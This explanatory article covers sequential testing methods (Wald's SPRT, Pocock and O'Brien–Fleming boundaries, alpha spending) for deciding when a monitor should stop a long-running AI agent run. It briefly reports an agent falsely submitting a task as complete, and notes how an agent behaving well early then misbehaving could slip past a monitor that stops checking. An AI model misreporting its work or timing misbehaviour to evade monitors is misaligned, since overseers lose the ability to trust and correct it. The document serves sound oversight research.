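# Sequential testing methods for deciding when a long-running agent should stop

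## Checking a running agent, and why repeated checks raise the error rate

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for evidence that arrives gradually, when someone checks it more than once and may act before all of it is in. Statisticians developed its main methods for factory inspection and clinical trials, and researchers now apply them to AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. A language model picks an action, the software around it (the harness) carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. Each pass through this loop is a step. A run is one agent's work on one task from first step to last, and it can take hundreds of steps.

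After any step, a person or program can check the record so far and decide whether to stop the run. Each check is another chance to stop a run that would have ended well. Sequential tests are rules for checking many times while keeping the chance of that mistake, over the whole run, below a chosen limit.

### How long runs last, and what a monitor sees

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Some projects run much longer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, and an earlier effort by dozens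 of agents that took 11 days.

Elapsed time can mislead, though, because a statistical test gets its evidence from the agent's steps. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price and then waits three weeks for the goods. Such a run lasts for weeks but may contain fewer steps than a coding run that takes an afternoon.

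Some runs have no planned end. 环球网's *OpenAI测试持久AI，可连续干活直到手动休眠* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a WIRED story, reported that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent Codex keeps working until the user puts it to sleep. Several classical methods need a maximum length set in advance, which such a run doesn't have.

A 50% time horizon measures task difficulty. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. People sometimes quote it as a run length, but METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns against this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than the experts on tasks they complete.

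In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) describes monitoring based on a record of each completed interaction: the prompt or context, the model's response, and any feedback from a user, a tool or the environment. The monitor computes a score from the record so far, which turns the run into a sequence of numbers. Often the score comes from a verifier, a model or program that rates the run after each step. Xie prefers to use this observable record because internal states differ between models and a deployer may not have access to them. When they are accessible, internal states can help. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on internal activations and could predict eventual failure from the first round of interaction, well before methods based only on behaviour.

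*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated with the help of AI tools. Faults tended to enter early, and in most of the runs the record already contained evidence that would have justified stopping. Because the study included only failed runs, it can't show how often the same warning signs appear in runs that go on to succeed, which is where a stopping rule's false alarms occur.

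### Three decisions that all get called stopping

Ending a failing run mainly saves time and money. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can judge their own budgets, names the two possible errors. A false abort stops a run that would have succeeded, and a false continue lets a doomed run go on, wasting more computation with every step.

Interrupting a run that has become unsafe is different, because one action may do all the damage. Anthropic used its own model to classify about a million tool calls and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A test that needs ten steps of evidence would finish too late to prevent such an action. In the 1,000-agent project, a classifier therefore screened each shell command or change to a file before it took effect, and a separate monitor went through the agents' actions offline.

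An agent may also stop because it judges its work done, and the more serious mistake then is usually to stop too soon. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) tested agents on watching simulated websites for an event. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never came, and the right behaviour was to keep watching. GPT-5.4 passed 70% of those tasks when it could wait only by sleeping for a fixed time, while every other combination of model and waiting tool passed 95 to 100%. In the failures, GPT-5.4 submitted the completion form while acknowledging that nothing had happened. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, also lists turns that end before the work is done among the behaviours developers may meet.

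Clinical trials have much the same division. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists three reasons to end a trial early: the treatment works, it does harm, or the trial has little chance of showing a benefit (called futility). Because the consequences of a mistake differ so much between these decisions, a threshold that suits one may be badly wrong for another.

### Null hypothesis, false alarm, miss and power

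A test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim to be rejected only on sufficient evidence. In a test for failure, the null hypothesis is that the run is healthy, meaning that it would end acceptably if left alone. Rejecting the null hypothesis means stopping the run. In a test for whether the work is finished, the natural null hypothesis is that the work is unfinished, so a false alarm means stopping before the work is done.

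A false alarm, or type I error, occurs when the test stops a healthy run. Alpha is the maximum allowed probability of a false alarm, often 5%. A miss, or type II error, occurs when the test never stops a failing run. Power is the share of failing runs that the test stops.

The moment of stopping has to be a stopping time: the rule that fixes it may use only what the monitor has seen so far. "Stop at the third warning" qualifies. "Stop at the step where the score was worst" does not, since nobody knows which step was worst until the run is over. In Xie's notation the alarm comes at

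τ = the first step t at which W_t(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b,

where the Z's are the scores, W_t is a statistic computed from them and b is the threshold. For a run of at most N steps, the false alarm rate is the probability that τ ≤ N when the run is healthy. Power is the probability of the same event when the run is failing.

These rates are calculated separately for healthy and failing runs, but someone who has just received an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. *Error control*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, works through 200 studies in which half the null hypotheses are true, alpha is 5% and power is 80%, which gives 5 false positives and 80 true ones. If only 20 of 200 agent runs are failing, the same test gives 9 false alarms and 16 correct ones. More than a third of its alarms are then wrong, although its false alarm rate is still 5%.

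### Per check or per run, within a run or across runs

An error rate can describe a single check or a whole run. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that people confuse the two. If you throw a twenty-sided die twenty times, the chance of at least one 8 is 64%, but the chance of an 8 on any particular throw is still 5%. A scientist who bases a conclusion on one test alone can reasonably use the single-test rate. An agent's operator needs the probability that at least one check in the run gives a false alarm, because a single alarm ends the run.

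The same paper acknowledges that the overall error rate of an exploratory procedure becomes impossible to calculate when nobody fixes the number of looks in advance, and it often isn't fixed for agent runs. *E-valuator* (2025), which turns verifier scores into a stopping rule, cites the unknown length of the run as one reason why checking after every action makes false alarms worse. Ruan and colleagues state their guarantee per run. The user chooses what share of eventually successful runs must survive all the checks, and the method divides the permitted losses among the early rounds.

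Evidence can also build up over many runs. METR launches six independent runs of each task to estimate how often an agent succeeds. Xie largely considers whether a deployed system's behaviour has changed over a stream of interactions, perhaps after a model update. An alarm there might lead operators to suspend a feature or call for an audit. Within one run, the steps depend heavily on each other, since step 40 builds on whatever step 39 left behind, and an alarm affects only that run. In practice, operators usually combine the two kinds of evidence by setting the threshold for a single run from a calibration set, which is a collection of past runs with known outcomes.

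### How repeated checks inflate the error

Suppose each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent. A healthy run passes all k checks with probability 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k, or about 40% for ten checks.

The checks would be roughly independent if each used only new data, but a monitor usually recomputes its test on everything gathered so far. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how this affects the error rate for binomial (yes/no), normal and exponential observations. Its figures for normal data have become the standard ones.

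| Looks, each at the 5% level | False alarm rate if independent | False alarm rate on accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |

Later simulations agree with the 1969 calculations. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials in which both groups of patients had the same survival, tested each trial up to five times and found a difference in about 14% of them. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* found an error rate of 19% with ten looks, adding 30 patients at each. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the 1969 calculations for binomial data by simulation and matched nearly all of them to the first significant figure.

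Repeated looks at accumulating data raise the error rate less than independent tests would, because successive looks share most of their data. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the correlation between two looks as the square root of the ratio of the information available at each. With ten equally spaced looks, the correlation between the first and the tenth is √0.1, or 0.32. Between the ninth and the tenth it is √0.9, or 0.95, so a run that passed the ninth look will very probably pass the tenth. *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent* (2007) examines the smallest possible extra look, the option of adding a single observation to n existing ones. For a test at the 5% level, this option raises the error rate by about 82/√n per cent of its original value in the standard case. With n = 100, the rate rises from 5% to 5.4%.

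Each further look adds less to the error rate than the one before, but if the looks go on without limit, a test at a fixed level is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) discusses this under the name "sampling to a foregone conclusion" and traces it to the law of the iterated logarithm. By that law, the standardised sum of n observations keeps coming close to √(2 ln ln n), even when there is no effect. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without bound, the sum eventually passes any fixed threshold.

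The iterated-logarithm bound, √(2 ln ln n), grows very slowly. It reaches 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% threshold, at n of about 900, and reaches 3 only near n = 10³⁹. The statistician I. J. Good joked that an experimenter sampling until a three-sigma result appeared would need billions of years, and he therefore called the objection to such sampling theoretical. At the 5% level, the problem is a practical one. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on website experiments whose owners watch the results continuously, simulated several stopping policies with up to 10,000 observations. Even a policy that took account of a post-hoc power calculation had more than twice its nominal error rate. A monitor that may keep checking forever must require stronger evidence as the data accumulate. E-processes, running measures of evidence that remain valid at every stopping time, provide a way to do this.

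### The flag example

In a simple model, a checker flags 5% of the steps in a healthy run and 20% of the steps in a failing run. The model assumes that flags at different steps are independent and that a failing run is failing from its first step. Both assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice, where errors come in clusters and many runs start well and go wrong partway.

The most obvious rule is to stop at the first flag. In runs of 50 steps, this rule catches 89% of failing runs within ten steps, but it also stops 40% of healthy runs by then and 92% by step 50.

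At the other extreme, the monitor waits until step 50 and counts the flags. Healthy runs average 2.5 flags and failing runs average 10. A rule that rejects at six or more flags has a false alarm rate of 3.8% and a power of 95%. This is a good test, but it saves no effort because every failing run has already used all its steps.

If the monitor also stops any run that has four or more flags at step 25, it ends 77% of failing runs 25 steps early, but the false alarm rate of the whole procedure rises from 3.8% to 5.7%. The step-25 check has a false alarm rate of 3.4% when used alone, and two independent checks with the same individual rates would have given 7.1%. The actual rate is lower because many of the false alarms at the two checks fall on the same runs. A healthy run with at least four flags at step 25 has a 44% chance of having at least six at step 50, compared with 3.8% for healthy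 runs in general.

If the monitor tests the count at the 5% level after each of the 50 steps, the false alarm rate reaches about 14.5%. Under that rule, a flag on the first step ends the run, which happens to one healthy run in twenty.

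## Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Repeating the test on the flag count after every step raised the false alarm rate to 14.5%. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this by tracking the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence so far is for a failing run than for a healthy one. The monitor updates the ratio after each step and stops when it reaches an upper or lower limit. The upper limit controls the false alarm rate across all the checks in a run, and nobody has to choose the number of checks in advance.

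The test came out of weapons testing. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the US Navy was comparing two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard practice was to fix the number of firings beforehand, for instance at 1,000. Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was obviously better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, analysts in a wartime research group at Columbia University, worked on the problem without fully solving it and took it to Wald. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

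### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose each step gives an observation X, which has distribution f₀ in a healthy run and f₁ in a failing run. If the steps are independent, the likelihood ratio after t steps is a product with one factor for each step:

Λ_t = [f₁(X₁)/f₀(X₁)] × [f₁(X₂)/f₀(X₂)] × … × [f₁(X_t)/f₀(X_t)]

It starts at 1. The user picks an upper boundary A above 1 and a lower boundary B below 1, and after each step the monitor applies the same rule:

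- If Λ_t ≥ A, stop and declare the run failing.
- If Λ_t ≤ B, stop and declare the run healthy.
- Otherwise, observe another step.

In the flag example, each flag multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each clean step multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. About eight clean steps cancel one flag.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log ratio rises by 1.386 at each flag and falls by 0.172 at each clean step, so it tends to increase in failing runs and decrease in healthy ones. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that the log ratio eventually crosses one of the boundaries with probability 1. The chance that the test lasts more than n steps shrinks at least geometrically in n, so the average length is finite.

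### Where the boundaries come from

Consider every sequence of observations that ends at the upper boundary. Each of these is at least A times as probable in a failing run as in a healthy one, because that is what a ratio of A means. Adding up their probabilities shows that the power is at least A times the false alarm rate. The same argument works in reverse at the lower boundary. If α′ and β′ are the actual false alarm and miss rates, then

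α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/A and β′ ≤ B(1 − α′).

If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both of these would be equalities. Solving them for target rates α and β gives Wald's boundaries:

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

The boundaries depend only on the target error rates. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, every test with both targets at 0.1% uses the same two boundaries, whatever kind of data it monitors. The distributions matter only for calculating the ratio.

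Wald's boundaries are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. Statisticians call this overshoot. The MIT notes describe a special case with no overshoot, in which each observation multiplies or divides the ratio by the same number t and both boundaries are whole powers of t. The flag example can overshoot, since three flags in a row take the ratio from 1 to 4, 16 and then 64, well past a boundary of 18.

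Fischer and Ramdas (2024) give limits on the error rates under the approximation in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. The false alarm rate is at most α/(1 − β), the miss rate at most β/(1 − α), and their sum at most α + β. At least one of the two rates therefore meets its target, but it may not be the one the user cares about. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the limit on false alarms is 5.6%, barely above the target. If β is instead 0.50, which a deployer might accept for a cheap monitor, the limit is 10%, twice the target.

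Wald argued that using these boundaries would not appreciably raise either error rate, and that the main drawback would be extra observations. A QuantEcon simulation fits this view. In 20,000 tests on two very different distributions, the error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, against targets of 5% and 10%. The tests needed 1.6 observations on average, so a single observation often carried the ratio far past its boundary.

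### Why 1/α is a safe upper boundary

The first inequality above also gives α′ ≤ 1/A, since the power can't exceed 1. Setting A = 1/α therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, however large the overshoot and however many failing runs the test misses. By the same reasoning, a lower boundary of β keeps the miss rate at or below β. For α = 0.05, the guarantee on false alarms only requires raising the upper boundary from Wald's 18 to 20.

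A second argument for 1/α covers more cases. In a healthy run, each step multiplies the ratio by a factor that averages exactly 1. In the flag example, the average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 0.20 + 0.80 = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit, plays a fair game and can't go into debt. By Ville's inequality, this gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units, even if the game never ends. Fischer and Ramdas stress that the observations don't have to be independent. The inequality holds as long as the next factor, given everything seen so far, averages no more than 1 in a healthy run.

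The safe boundaries are usually stricter than necessary, again because of overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the loss with a method called boosting. They count any ratio above 1/α as only 1/α and, before each observation, calculate the most they can inflate the next factor while keeping its average at or below 1. In simulations with normally distributed data, this saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the observations when the test had only an upper boundary. Older corrections by the statistician David Siegmund did even better in a simple normal example. Fischer and Ramdas recommend them where they apply, but the corrections require stronger assumptions about the data.

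### The flag example in numbers

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, Wald's upper boundary is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the lower is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Since each step either has a flag or doesn't, the test can be written as a table of counts.

| Flags so far | Alarm if the latest flag came by step | Declare healthy if there is no further flag by step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14 |
| 1 | – | 23 |
| 2 | – | 32 |
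| 3 | 10 | 41 |
| 4 | 19 | 50 |
| 5 | 28 | 59 |

Each additional flag makes both limits nine steps later, though the shift can differ slightly far into very long runs. Two flags are never enough for an alarm, because they bring the ratio to at most 16.

A result known as Wald's identity gives the average length. For independent steps, the average log ratio at the moment of stopping equals the average number of steps multiplied by the average change per step. If overshoot is ignored, the log ratio at stopping is either ln A = 2.890 or ln B = −2.251. The average change per step is

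- 0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172 = 0.140 in a failing run
- 0.05 × 1.386 − 0.95 × 0.172 = −0.094 in a healthy run.

Failing runs reach the upper boundary 90% of the time and the lower boundary 10% of the time, so their average length is (0.90 × 2.890 − 0.10 × 2.251)/0.140, or 17 steps. For healthy runs, it is (0.05 × 2.890 − 0.95 × 2.251)/(−0.094), or 21 steps.

These formulas are too optimistic about how long the test takes here, because each flag causes a large jump in the log-likelihood ratio and the overshoot past the threshold takes time to accumulate. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences of flags gives the exact figures.

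| | Target or Wald's formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 5% | 3.1% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 8.9% |
| Average steps, failing run | 17 | 21 |
| Average steps, healthy run | 21 | 24 |

By the usual normal approximation, a fixed-length test would need 34 steps to meet the same targets. This figure is also slightly too low, because flags come in whole numbers. The shortest fixed-length test that meets both targets takes 38 steps and raises an alarm at five or more flags. Wald's test uses 45% fewer steps than this on failing runs and 38% fewer on healthy ones.

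These are averages, and some runs take much longer. About 12% of failing runs and 14% of healthy runs need more than the 38 steps of the fixed test. At step 50, 6% of failing runs and 4% of healthy runs are still undecided. If all runs end at step 50, the undecided failing runs become misses, and power falls from 91% to 86%. Stopping early therefore gives less power than waiting until step 50 and counting flags, which had a power of 95%.

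A common remedy, described in TU Berlin's notes, is to force a decision at the maximum length by choosing whichever hypothesis the ratio favours at that point. This would turn some of the misses into alarms and add some false alarms. It is useful when the decision still matters after the run, for example in judging whether to trust the output, but it can't save any of the run's computation.

### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

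Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any test whose false alarm and miss rates are both no higher than an SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average as the SPRT, both when the null hypothesis is true and when the alternative is true. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong, since one might have thought that a test could finish sooner on failing runs by taking longer on healthy ones.

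The theorem has three conditions that matter for agents:

- Each hypothesis specifies one complete probability distribution, known in advance.
- The observations are independent.
- Every observation in the run comes from the same distribution, so the run is either healthy throughout or failing throughout.

The theorem also compares tests by their actual error rates. With Wald's boundaries, the test in the flag example is the fastest possible with a 3.1% false alarm rate and an 8.9% miss rate, but a test whose error rates reached the allowed 5% and 10% could be faster. The theorem covers only the two hypothesized flag rates. At a flag rate of 11%, between the healthy and failing rates, the test takes about 34 steps on average because the log ratio has almost no drift.

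### Do agent runs meet the conditions?

The test assumes known distributions, but a deployer can only estimate the flag rate of healthy runs from a calibration set, and the next batch of tasks may be harder. If healthy runs actually have flags on 8% of their steps instead of 5%, the test in the example stops 16% of them instead of 3.1%, and the monitor's own calculations would not reveal the problem.

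A wrong guess about the healthy rate can break the false alarm guarantee. One defence is to set that rate at the highest value the deployer considers plausible. For simple data such as flags, a test with the safe boundary 1/α then keeps the guarantee for every run with a lower rate too. The failing rate is easier to deal with, because a wrong guess only reduces the test's power or makes it slower. Fischer and Ramdas describe replacing the guess at each step with an estimate from the earlier observations. This preserves the guarantee because the next factor still averages 1 in a healthy run, but the test needs more observations than it would if the failing rate were known.

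The assumption that steps are independent is probably the least realistic of the test's conditions. One bug can cause ten flags as the same test keeps failing or the same missing file keeps producing errors. The SPRT would count these as ten independent pieces of evidence and multiply the likelihood ratio by 4 for each, or by more than a million in total (4¹⁰).

Much milder clustering also raises the false alarm rate. Suppose each fault in a healthy run causes three flags in a row, and flags still make up 5% of all steps. The false alarm rate in the example rises from 3.1% to about 16%, because a single fault in the first eight steps is now enough to end the run. According to TU Berlin's notes, using the independent-data formula on dependent observations can push error rates orders of magnitude above their targets.

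The correct fix for dependent observations is to calculate each factor from the probability of the next observation given everything before it. If flags tend to repeat after a fault in both healthy and failing runs, the second and third flags of a cluster carry little information, and their factors should be close to 1. If the conditional probabilities for healthy runs are right, the 1/α guarantee holds again, but the optimality theorem still doesn't apply. Estimating these probabilities also takes far more calibration data than estimating a single flag rate.

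The SPRT assumes that a run's state does not change, so a failing run is failing from its first step. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead divides a failing run into a valid early part and a part already on a path to failure, starting at the first critical error that the agent never corrects. Until that error happens, the run looks healthy and the likelihood ratio falls.

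That fall delays detection if the run later goes wrong. After 40 healthy steps in the flag example, the log ratio averages about −3.8. If the run then starts failing, the likelihood ratio takes about 48 more steps to reach the safe boundary of 20 under Wald's approximation, compared with about 21 steps for a run that was failing from the start. Methods based on cumulative sums limit this delay by stopping the evidence from falling below a floor.

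The first-round predictions of Ruan and colleagues seem to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true. An agent may be likely to fail from the start because its task is too hard, even though it has not yet made a mistake. The right test depends on whether "failing" means that the run will probably end badly or that something has already gone wrong.

*E-valuator* uses the first meaning. Its two hypotheses are that the final output will be correct and that it will be incorrect, and it compares the distributions of whole sequences of verifier scores under each. Scores can therefore change during a run without violating the hypotheses. But if successful and unsuccessful runs have the same distribution of score sequences, no test based on those scores can do better than guessing.

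### The risk in declaring a run healthy

Wald's lower boundary makes sense for inspecting a batch of shells because the shells don't get worse after the inspectors accept them. But an agent run continues after the monitor classifies it as healthy, and its later steps may be the most consequential.

In the flag example, the test classifies 49% of healthy runs as healthy at step 14, because they have had no flags. This rises to 71% by step 23 and 83% by step 32. If monitoring stops once a run is classified as healthy, a run that first goes wrong at step 33 has an 83% chance of no longer being monitored. The 8.9% miss rate doesn't include such cases, because it applies only to runs that were failing from the start. An agent that behaved well early on and misbehaved later would escape detection in the same way.

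The simplest alternative is to drop the lower boundary and keep monitoring until the run ends or the ratio reaches 1/α. *E-valuator* likewise accepts a run as successful only if it reaches its end without an alarm. In the flag example, this one-sided test with a boundary of 20 stops about 3% of healthy runs, no matter how long they last. It catches every run that was failing from the start if the run goes on long enough, taking about 26 steps on average. Removing the lower boundary doesn't weaken the false alarm guarantee, because the argument for 1/α doesn't depend on it.

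Continuous monitoring takes more compute, especially if the verifier is a large model. A deployer could reduce this by checking less often, for example every fifth step, after the ratio falls below the lower boundary. This seems much safer than switching the monitor off, although it will take longer to notice a late failure.

### AgentAssay: testing an agent over repeated trials

Researchers have used Wald's test to end debates between several models and to test whole agents before release. Bhardwaj (2026) uses it for the second purpose in *AgentAssay*, a software framework for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or underlying model. Because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, a single trial provides little evidence, and repeated trials are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to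 $15 per complex run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Each observation in this test is the result of one complete run, marked as a pass or a fail. If p is the agent's pass rate on a scenario, the hypotheses are

H₀: p ≥ θ and H₁: p ≤ θ − δ,

where θ is the required pass rate and δ is the smallest drop worth detecting. With θ = 0.90 and δ = 0.10, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 and each failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.10 = 2. AgentAssay uses Wald's approximate boundaries. Reaching the upper one means that the agent has regressed, and reaching the lower one means that it passes.

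For these values with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, Bhardwaj gives average lengths of 52 trials for an agent that still meets the standard and 34 for one that has regressed, compared with 109 for a fixed-length test. But the paper's formulas give about 54 trials in both cases. A fixed-length test of the same two pass rates needs roughly 100 trials, so the expected saving is a little under half.

Bhardwaj measured a larger saving than the theoretical average. Across ten combinations of model and scenario, with 25 repetitions of each, the SPRT always took 22 trials where the fixed test took 100, a saving of 78%, and the mean cost of a check fell from $0.287 to $0.064. But the agents passed every trial. The number of trials never varied because an unbroken string of passes always reaches the lower boundary at the same point. The saving exceeded the theoretical average because an agent that never fails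 takes fewer trials to clear than one that only just meets the standard.

Both the fixed test and the SPRT had a measured power of zero because there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the SPRT passes a perfect agent, but not how reliably or quickly it detects one that has become worse. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. A separate comparison of behavioural features, such as which tools the agent called and how much it wrote, had a reported power of 86%, but this was for detecting changes in behaviour, not a fall in the pass rate.

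AgentAssay fits Wald's assumptions better than a monitor inside a run does. Each trial starts afresh, so independence is more plausible, although Bhardwaj notes that cached responses or a model update during testing could break it. The pass rate should also stay constant across trials if nobody changes the agent. Stopping at the lower boundary is also less risky, because the developers have finished testing that version.

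However, the test doesn't show when to stop a particular run. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% meets the standard in the example, but one in ten of its runs still fails, and the verdict doesn't identify which. Each observation also requires a finished run with a known result, which a monitor doesn't have while the run is still going. Bhardwaj did not evaluate agents that take hundreds of steps. For those agents, the two uses would also differ greatly in how much computation they save. AgentAssay saves whole trials, while a monitor inside a run saves the remaining steps of the current trial.

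## Planned checkpoints: interim boundaries and alpha spending

Wald's test checks the data after every observation and has no fixed end. Clinical trials rarely work that way, because each check requires a report and a committee meeting, and the budget sets a maximum number of patients. Trial statisticians therefore developed group-sequential tests, which check the data a few times on a planned schedule and use stricter thresholds than a single test would need. An agent's step limit is similar to a trial's maximum number of patients.

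### The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

At each check, the statistician calculates a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the evidence so far and what the null hypothesis predicts. A single two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. With several checks, the statistician must set the thresholds so that the overall chance of ever crossing one is 5% when the null hypothesis is true.

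Many sets of thresholds satisfy this condition. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) reviews the two best known, both for equally spaced checks. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 to use the same threshold at every check. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 to start with a very high threshold and lower it over time, using c × √(K/j) at check j of K. Both methods use a numerical search to find the constant, which for five checks is 2.41 for Pocock and 2.04 for O'Brien and Fleming.

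| Check | Pocock boundary | Equivalent p-value | O'Brien–Fleming boundary | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary gives a real chance of stopping at the first check, but it makes the last check harder to pass. A final z-score of 2.2, which would be significant in a single test, isn't significant under Pocock's rule. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary almost rules out stopping at the first check, but its last threshold is close to the 1.96 used in a single test.

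About 61% of published group-sequential trials use the second kind, O'Brien–Fleming-type rules, according to *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026). For one sepsis trial with three checks, the paper compares such a rule with a constant threshold that behaves much like Pocock's. The chance of a false stop at the first check was 0.01% under the O'Brien–Fleming rule and 1.03% under the constant threshold. The constant threshold also had a 29% chance of detecting the assumed benefit then. Trial designers accept slower detection because early results are noisy, and a trial that stops on a lucky early result will overestimate how well the treatment works.

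This reason matters less for agents, because a monitor only has to decide whether to stop a run, and nobody needs an accurate estimate of how badly the run was going. Stopping early also saves the most steps.

The two boundary shapes can serve different decisions in the same study. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, a protocol for testing chloroquine and other drugs, plans checks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the trial. Its guideline thresholds are Pocock-type for harm (2.37, 2.37 and 2.36) and O'Brien–Fleming-type for benefit (4.33, 2.96 and 2.36). The investigators didn't need definitive proof of harm before acting. An agent's deployer could likewise use a flatter boundary for signs of unsafe behaviour than for signs of wasted effort.

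### Spending functions

The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries require a fixed number of equally spaced checks, but real schedules slip. For example, the CORRECT trial of a colorectal cancer drug planned interim checks at about 30% and 70% of the expected deaths but held them at 51.7% and 74.2%.

In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a way to handle this. Instead of fixing the thresholds, the trial fixes a spending function, a schedule that gives the share of alpha it may have used by each point. Time on this schedule is the information fraction t, the share of the planned maximum evidence collected so far. The function starts at 0 when t = 0 and reaches alpha when t = 1. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two standard functions, which roughly reproduce the two earlier boundaries:

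- Pocock-type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming-type: α(t) = 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, or 1.96 for α = 5%. A third option is to spend alpha uniformly, with α(t) = αt.

| Share of the run | Pocock-type | O'Brien–Fleming-type | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48% | 0.001% | 1% |
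| 40% | 2.62% | 0.19% | 2% |
| 60% | 3.54% | 1.14% | 3% |
| 80% | 4.32% | 2.84% | 4% |
| 100% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5% |

To turn these amounts into thresholds, the statistician works through the checks in order. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) writes out the case of two checks. Without a lower boundary, its equations for a one-sided test become

P(Z₁ ≥ b₁) = α₁ and P(Z₁ < b₁, Z₂ ≥ b₂) = α₂,

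where α₁ and α₂ are the amounts spent at each check. The first equation gives b₁ directly. The second counts only runs that passed the first check, so it requires the joint distribution of the two z-scores.

In a two-sided test with the Pocock-type function, the first check, at 20% of the planned information, may use a false-alarm probability of 1.48%, which gives a threshold of 2.44. The second check may use another 1.14%. A separate test at that level would need a threshold of 2.53, but the joint calculation gives 2.43 because many of the healthy runs that would cross the threshold at the second check have already crossed at the first. Later thresholds are calculated the same way. If a check comes late, the statistician evaluates the spending function at the actual information fraction and solves for the new threshold.

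### Futility boundaries

Many trials also have a lower boundary, which ends the trial when it has little chance of showing a benefit. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* explains that statisticians usually calculate this boundary from a second spending function for beta, the permitted miss rate.

The shape of this function matters too. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed myeloma trial as if it had been group-sequential, using a hazard ratio where values below 1 favour the new treatment. At the second check, a design with Pocock-type spending would have stopped for futility, because the observed ratio of 0.88 was above the limit of 0.85. With O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, the trial would have continued, because the observed ratio of 0.87 was below the limit of 0.88.

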